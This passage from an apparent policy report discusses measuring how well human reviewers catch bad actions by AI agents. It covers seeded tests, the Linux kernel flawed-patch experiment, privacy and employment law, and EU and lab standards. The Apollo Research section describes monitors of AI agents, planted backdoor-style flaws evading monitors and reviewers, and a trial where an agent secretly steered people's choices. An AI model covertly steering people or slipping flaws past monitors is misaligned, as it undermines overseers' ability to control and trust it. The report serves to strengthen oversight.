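The limit of four bad actions helps check whether reviewers catch real bad requests as often as planted ones. Suppose the team refused 80% of the planted requests, and the judges confirmed that 60 of the real high-risk requests it refused were bad. If the team also caught 80% of the real bad requests, it would have missed about 15 among roughly 14,500 high-risk approvals. A random sample of 900 of those approvals would contain about one bad request on average, and four or more only about 1.5% of the time. Finding four would suggest that the team had missed about 64 bad requests and caught only about 48%. Finding none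 would be reassuring, because a team that caught 48% would get that result only about 2% of the time.

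## Is it fair to test reviewers without telling them?

The six reviewers in that programme would each see about eight planted requests a day. Their employer could keep the programme secret, or tell them it exists without revealing which requests are planted.

The case for secrecy is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested, as hospital staff did when auditors watched them clean their hands. Also, when a reviewer misses a harmful action, much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to rely on an inattentive reviewer, such as a customer whose records the agent deletes.

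The objections to covert testing are that it deceives reviewers, uses their time without asking and may humiliate those who fail. Reviewers who find out may also stop trusting whoever ran the test. For paid staff, the deception and loss of trust matter more than the time, since eight test items a day at 30 seconds each take only four minutes.

Airports partly disclose their tests. At the one Buser and colleagues studied, screeners knew that threat image projection was running but not which bags it had altered, and they discussed each covert test afterwards. Telling people in advance that some of what they see will be fake removes much of the deception. It makes the measurement only slightly less accurate as long as the tests never stop, because any extra care they prompt becomes part of ordinary work.

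### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The nearest precedent in a real approval queue is an experiment on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers. Developers email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, and maintainers decide whether to accept them. During the dispute over the experiment, the developer Willy Tarreau (2021) pointed out that some maintainers do this in the evenings in their spare time.

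In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would accept small patches that secretly created security flaws. Wu and Lu (2020) explain in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they looked for places in the code where only one condition for a security flaw was missing, then wrote a patch that fixed a real, minor bug but also supplied that condition. Each patch changed fewer than five lines. If a maintainer replied that the patch looked good, they would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and offer a correct one.

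The researchers sent the patches under two invented names, one of them "James Bond", although the kernel's rules require contributors to identify themselves. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board (2021) later found, in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, that maintainers had accepted none of the three flawed patches. The maintainers did accept a fourth patch, which was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break.

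The board concluded that the review process had "worked as intended". Three refusals out of three are weak evidence for that, since the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 29%. The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the researchers' paper, also found that maintainers had refused some of the patches for reasons not necessarily related to the planted flaws. Wu and Lu's account gives the impression that maintainers had approved all three flawed patches before the researchers stepped in. The committee found the paper's description of the experiment "in some cases misleading".

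Wu and Lu did not consult their university's ethics board beforehand because they believed they were studying a process, not people. Security researchers objected in November 2020, after the two shared a summary of the paper on Twitter. The conference's chairs then asked Wu and Lu to take the matter to the ethics board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research and so fell outside its authority. The paper stayed in the programme. The conference's committee later said that asking for the review so late had been a mistake, and found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment.

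In April 2021 another member of the group sent the kernel developers a batch of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2021), who maintains the kernel's stable releases, thought they were a second experiment. He announced a ban on all contributions from the university in an email that said "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on". The university suspended the research the same day. The Linux Foundation demanded that the university identify every flawed patch, withdraw the research and ensure that people consented to future experiments, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. The researchers apologised on 24 April and withdrew the paper two days later, before the conference could vote on retracting it.

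The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes the April patches as poor work sent in good faith, not an experiment. The earlier deception had made honest mistakes look like another trick, and Pavel Machek (2021), a kernel developer, asked whether his community now owed the researchers an apology.

Kernel developers then re-examined 435 earlier changes by the Minnesota researchers and others at the university. They found 39 that still needed fixing and 25 that were faulty when maintainers accepted them but had since been fixed. About 15% of these accepted changes had been faulty, though nearly all came from honest attempts to fix bugs. This is better evidence that mistakes get through review than the experiment, in which maintainers missed none of the three flawed patches. But it does not give a detection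 rate, because nobody counted the faulty patches that maintainers had refused.

### Which objections apply to an employer's test?

An employer who ran tests in the way described for the team of six would avoid most of what made the kernel experiment objectionable:

| | Kernel experiment | Employer's seeded tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | Nobody in the kernel project | The organisation responsible for the queue |
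| What reviewers knew | Nothing | That some requests are fake, but not which |
| Whose time it used | That of people who did not work for the university | Paid working time |
| What prevented harm | The researchers had to speak up before anyone applied the patch | The approval buttons are disconnected |
| When reviewers learned the truth | Months later, from public discussion of the paper | Straight after each answer |
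| Whether they could decline | No | Rarely, unless the employer offers other work |

The delay in telling people about the test was particularly harmful. One reviewer spotted a flawed patch and took the time to explain the fix to someone who appeared to be a beginner. The Technical Advisory Board called this wasted effort to teach "especially hurtful".

In the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, readers debated the comparison with workplace tests. One thought people were exaggerating a trivial waste of time, and said his own employer's fake phishing emails were annoying but hardly unethical. Another replied that someone senior authorises such emails and that employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of their job. One of the researchers who first complained to the conference argued that wasted time is a harm in itself,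 and that universities must meet a higher standard than businesses.

The reply is right about authorisation, which is the most important difference between the two cases, but it is less convincing about consent. A reviewer who needs the job cannot easily reject its conditions, so signing an employment contract doesn't show that they are happy to be deceived. An employer therefore has to make the test fair in other ways, by announcing the programme, keeping it harmless and limiting how the scores are used.

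The researchers explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked permission because maintainers would then "be on the lookout" for the patches. They could have asked for volunteers willing to receive flawed patches at unpredictable times over the following year. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require such explicit agreement for any experiment on developers. Under the guidelines, accepting patches implies consent to honest contributions but not to deliberately flawed ones. IEEE S&P suggested using a simulated project instead. However, volunteers may be more careful than other reviewers, and people in a simulation have nothing of their own at risk.

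An ethics board's approval doesn't guarantee that a test is fair either. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) points out that such boards typically lack the expertise to judge security research. A company could ask a small group, including a reviewer and someone outside the team's management, to look at the actual test items. This would also help it avoid another case like the false bonus or Ebola ones.

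### What should happen to someone who fails?

In the airport's covert tests, a chance failure can easily be mistaken for carelessness. A screener who finds 79% of items, the average in these tests, has about a 51% chance of failing at least one of three tests.

Suppose a company has 100 reviewers, of whom 90 catch 80% of bad requests and ten catch only 50%. The company gives each reviewer five test items and formally warns anyone who misses two or more. About 24 of the better reviewers and eight of the weaker ones would receive a warning, so three quarters of the warnings would go to the better reviewers. With 100 test items each and a warning for anyone who caught fewer than 65, nearly all the warnings would go to the weaker ten. Real reviewers would not fall into two such distinct groups, which makes small samples even less suitable for deciding whom to discipline.

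The company can do three things with the results, and they need different amounts of evidence:

- *Group reporting* combines everyone's results and names nobody. A few items per person are enough, and the company can use the results to improve the approval screen or reduce the workload.
- *Retraining* costs a person some time and perhaps some pride. Optional training can follow from a weak hint, but compulsory training singles people out and needs a score reliable enough for judging individuals.
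- *Sanctions*, such as a pay cut or dismissal, can do lasting harm. They need a reliable score and evidence that the person, and not the conditions, caused the misses.

A reviewer's score can be consistently low for reasons that are not the reviewer's fault. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only a short description refused far fewer bad requests than those with the fullest display. A reviewer who always works with a poor display, or always covers the busiest shift, would score badly month after month, and more test items would only make the company more certain that the reviewer was to blame. Before blaming anyone, a manager should check how colleagues did on the same items, with the same display and a similar workload. If most of them missed the same requests, the remedy is a better display or fewer requests.

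Managers can object that scores change nothing if they have no consequences. If a company knows that one reviewer approves most bad requests and leaves that person in charge of a live database, it has chosen to put its customers at risk. Airports act on individual results through mandatory retraining and sometimes rewards or penalties.

This is a good argument for consequences but a weaker one for punishment. A company can move a reviewer to low-risk requests while it finds out what went wrong, which protects customers immediately. Punishing misses also gives reviewers a reason to refuse anything doubtful. Ana could protect her job by becoming as cautious as Carla, but she would then refuse many more requests needlessly.

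Disciplining a reviewer is easier to defend when the evidence does not depend on a few test items. A reviewer who approves 200 long requests in two minutes cannot have read them. If the workload allowed enough time and colleagues working on the same queue read theirs, a manager has good grounds to treat this as misconduct.

### What does the law allow an employer to record?

Test scores, review times and records of opened pages are personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the employer can link them to a reviewer, so the employer needs a legal basis for collecting them. Regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse consent, so most companies would have to rely on their legitimate interest in catching dangerous actions and weigh it against the reviewers' interests.

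Several duties follow:

- *Notice.* The employer must tell reviewers what it collects, why, who receives it and how long it will keep it. This makes a wholly secret programme very hard to justify, but it does not require a warning before each test item.
- *Proportionality.* The employer may collect only what it needs for its stated purpose. Timing the approval screen is much easier to defend than tracking a reviewer's eyes or recording everything on their monitor. A company that collects data to improve its displays also can't freely reuse the data to dismiss people.
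- *Impact assessment.* The employer must assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. European regulators give systematic monitoring of employees as an example.
- *Human judgement.* The GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, such as automatically suspending anyone whose score falls below a threshold.

National employment law adds rules on consultation. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. This includes systems that record review times.

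The European Court of Human Rights has also ruled on secret monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an employee's private messages. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted ten days of hidden cameras in a supermarket where the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft, but said that a slight suspicion would not be enough. Routine tests of reviewers start with no suspicion of anyone, so the second ruling offers little support for keeping the tests secret.

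The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR after it left the European Union. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and employers there have wide freedom to monitor their own systems. New York requires employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. California's privacy law covers employees of larger businesses and requires the collection of their data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. An American employer with a unionised workforce may also have to bargain over monitoring. A company with reviewers in several countries could simplify compliance by following the strictest rules everywhere.

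### Who may test the users of a consumer product?

If the company that makes a coding agent tests developers who work alone, no employer has authorised the test. The company's terms of service might already allow research to improve the product.

Facebook relied on such terms in 2012 when it changed the mix of emotional posts that 689,003 users saw to test whether this affected what they wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *PNAS* and argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

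Regulators have also objected to companies hiding important facts in long agreements. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers to install software that tracked their browsing. Sears had disclosed the full extent of the tracking only in a lengthy licence agreement, which the commission alleged was deceptive. The GDPR requires a request for consent to stand apart from other terms. A company that relied on its legitimate interests instead of consent would still have to inform users and let them object.

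Technology companies can reply that they constantly test different designs and prices on customers without asking. The researcher who defended the complaint on LWN drew a useful distinction between neutral changes and deliberate deception. Changing a button's colour is neutral, but showing users a fake request to delete their home directory deceives them and may frighten them.

The company should ask users to consent to the tests separately from the terms of service, explain that some requests will be fake, and let users turn the tests off at any time. People who agree will probably be more careful than those who decline, so their detection rate may overstate how well users as a whole review requests. To help gauge this bias, the company can report how many people declined and compare how long each group takes to approve real requests.

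The results should go to the user first. If an employer pays for the account and wants individual scores, the company that supplies them is helping to monitor staff. The employer then has to give those staff the same notice and protection as reviewers in a queue. An outside researcher who wants to run such a test needs permission from both the company and the users, because a fake request from a stranger would repeat the Minnesota experiment on someone's own computer.

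## What do laws and proposed standards ask organisations to measure?

A company that ran the programme for a team of six would know roughly how many bad actions its reviewers catch, but few laws require companies to measure this. European rules require that people be able to oversee certain AI systems effectively, and data protection regulators expect human review to be more than a formality, but neither sets a minimum detection rate. American airports and clinical laboratories face stricter rules.

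### The EU AI Act

The oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or keep regulated products safe. A coding agent that asks to run `npm test` would normally fall outside this group.

The main provision, the European Commission's *Article 14*, currently requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and keep the system's automatic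 logs for at least six months.

Neither article requires anyone to count the errors that overseers catch. A provider might claim to meet the awareness duty with an on-screen warning, although a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve a bad action. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight is not "effective" if people miss most errors in a test, but the Act sets no limit on how many they may miss. Its most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work, but the rule sets no standard for how well they perform.

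*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that human oversight requirements are hard to check with traditional compliance testing. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a deployer could defeat a well-designed approval screen by sending one reviewer 1,000 requests a day.

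These duties do not apply yet because a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Draft standards and deliberate errors

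The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose details the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had reached that stage, and it covers quality management.

A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias", according to the contents listed by the German standards body DIN in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to describe a full test programme. The heading doesn't show whether the test must involve real overseers or whether they must reach a particular score. Public consultation in Germany closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, and the wording may still change.

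Spain's AI supervisory agency gives more concrete advice. AESIA (2025) recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how people respond. In its example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor should spot the mistake and enter the right dose. This is effectively a seeded test, but the guide is not legally binding and sets no pass mark.

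AESIA wants the mode available only in test environments, because a false output in real use could cause a real error. That risk is a good reason to keep a fake insulin dose away from a patient's pump, but a weaker objection to a fake approval request whose buttons are disconnected. If testing happens only in a separate environment, doctors also know it is a test, so they may do better than they would in real use.

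### "Meaningful" review in data protection law

The GDPR restricts serious decisions that software makes alone. A company can avoid this restriction by having a person take part, so regulators have had to say what kind of participation counts.

The EU's data protection authorities finalised guidelines in 2018 that say oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. When the organisation assesses the risks, it should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The Dutch authority warned in 2025 that time pressure or an unclear screen can undermine a review.

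The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea in 2023 to Uber's decisions to block drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. A company that cannot show what its reviewers did may therefore fail to convince a court that a person made the decision.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, comes closer to asking for measurement by advising organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely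 automated.

The regulator sets no minimum rate of disagreement, which is sensible because a minimum would have the same faults as a rejection quota. Under the guidance, frequent agreement is a reason to ask for other evidence, such as through "mystery shopping". The organisation supplies deliberately misleading data and checks whether the reviewer disagrees with the system's answer. The guidance suggests this test, but the law does not require it. The suggestion concerns decisions about people, so it would not cover an agent's request to delete a company's source code.

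### Sectors that already test detection

US law requires operational testing of airport screeners and an annual review of their proficiency. Pistillo and colleagues cite this law as a precedent for testing the people who oversee AI agents, and note that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses threat image projection. But a duty to test does not ensure that anyone uses the results well. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the TSA to make sure its testing data were complete and fully used.

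Clinical laboratories have to pass proficiency tests. For most of the substances and conditions that federal rules cover, an approved outside organisation sends the laboratory five samples, without the answers, three times a year. The laboratory normally has to get at least four of the five right. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, it can face sanctions, including an order to stop that kind of testing.

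One round of five samples is too small to judge a laboratory, but repeated rounds help. A laboratory that gets 60% of samples right would pass about a third of its rounds by luck. Over three rounds, it would have a 74% chance of failing at least two, compared with about 0.2% for a laboratory that gets 95% right.

People who examine cervical smears also take individual tests, at least once a year. They have two hours to examine ten slides and need a score of 90%. They fail if they call even one slide normal when it shows cancer or a serious precancerous change. Someone who fails twice must have further training, and the laboratory must re-examine their slides until they pass. An organisation that tested reviewers of agents' actions could weight its items in the same way, so that missing the deletion of a live database lowered a reviewer's score more than missing an unnecessary download.

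These laboratory samples are not disguised, unlike projected weapons or the fake cases in Houston, so staff can take extra care with them. The rules therefore require laboratories to handle the test samples like patients' samples, within the normal workload. Laboratories may not compare results before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere for analysis, and a laboratory that intentionally sends them elsewhere can lose its certificate. Proficiency tests show whether a laboratory *can* get the right answer, but they are weaker evidence of how carefully it works on an ordinary day.

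### What the Gradient Institute proposes

Reid and colleagues wrote their August 2026 report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. To check whether reviewers are overloaded, they advise organisations to track six things:

| Measure | What it can show about scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Age of the approval queue | Whether requests are piling up |
| Approvals per hour | Whether anyone could have read them all |
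| Dwell time, or time spent on each request | Whether a long request got only a glance |
| Escalation rate, the share passed to someone else | Whether reviewers ask for help |
| Override rate, the share refused or changed | Whether reviewers ever object |
| Seeded-error detection rate | How many planted errors reviewers catch |

The first five metrics come from ordinary records, so they can reveal impossible workloads but share the weaknesses of approval rates and decision times. Only the sixth measures detection, and it requires the organisation to run tests.

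Reid and colleagues also propose testing whether reviewers understand systems in which several agents hand work to one another. An organisation would pick completed tasks and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why it happened and where someone could have intervened. It would then record how accurate they were, how long they took, which handovers they missed and how confident they felt. This could expose a problem that reviewers can't see in any single request, such as one agent collecting customer data and another sending it away.

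The report sets no target for any of these measures and doesn't commit the Australian government to adopting them.

### What Apollo Research proposes

Pistillo and colleagues, of Apollo Research, want the largest AI companies to report how well people oversee the agents that now do much of the companies' own research. In November 2026 they proposed that a US government centre draw up a reporting standard, with outside assessors checking the results. Two of their measures use seeded flaws:

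- the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers
- the share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that staff override, when the decision is one the company has reserved for people, such as whether to start a large training run.

Statements from Anthropic and OpenAI support the finding that nobody has published a test of the people who review these monitors' alerts. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 hired testers measured how people answer permission prompts, not how its own staff handle what the monitors flag.

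The first measure needs a more precise definition. Pistillo and colleagues want it to reflect failures by human reviewers, but they also describe it as the share of flaws that neither the monitors nor people identify. Suppose a tester plants 1,000 flaws, the monitors flag 900, and reviewers dismiss 810 of those as harmless. If people find none of the other 100, the measure by that description is only 10%, even though 91% of the flaws led to no action. A company should therefore also report how many of the flagged flaws its reviewers correctly confirmed.

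A company would also learn little about its reviewers by planting flaws at random among all the agents' work. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. A flagged planted flaw would reach a person about once in 2,000 times, unless the filters classified it as unusually serious. The tester would have to put some flaws directly into the queue for human review.

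The second measure addresses rubber-stamping at the top of a company, where one bad approval could do the most harm. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They do not say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the agent's influence is unclear. Top-level decisions are also rare. A company that makes ten a year could not plant many false proposals without senior staff noticing, and a score based on three or four would be unreliable.

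Their list of measures also lacks a false alarm rate, so companies should report how often people reject sound proposals too.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how long people take to deal with a flagged problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

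### Would companies game the scores?

If a regulator published detection rates, companies would have a reason to make their tests easy, as employers can with fake phishing emails. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 95% of blatant test items and 40% of subtle ones. The company could accurately report a detection rate of 89.5% if it used nine blatant items for every subtle one, or 67.5% if it used equal numbers.

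Some remedies can be drawn from the laboratory rules. An outside body could choose the test items, keep them secret and replace them regularly, while the company reported raw counts and results for each level of difficulty. Re-reviewing real approvals would provide a check, because making the test items easier doesn't reduce the number of real misses. These precautions would make gaming harder but not impossible, and even without gaming, the score probably overstates how well reviewers detect real problems, as Pistillo and colleagues caution.

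A safer first step would be to require companies to run the tests and disclose the method and results, without setting a pass mark. Companies would still want to look good, but they could release a product whatever their score. Regulators could set a minimum once they knew what scores competent teams achieve on the same items.

### Could a good score shift the blame?

After an accident, a company could also use a passing score against its own staff, arguing that the oversight system had passed its test and so the reviewer who approved the action must have been careless. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

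The detection rate is a good answer to such a company. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests and faces 20 real ones a year. Even if they work as carefully as they did in the test, they have an 88% chance of missing at least one. A company that knows the detection rate knows that misses will happen and has chosen to rely on that reviewer anyway. If one miss could destroy a customer's records, the company needs another safeguard, such as a backup or a delay before deletion.

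This argument protects reviewers only if the company records the workload and approval screen in use when the score was measured, because a reviewer who caught 90% of test items at 100 requests a day may catch far fewer at 400.
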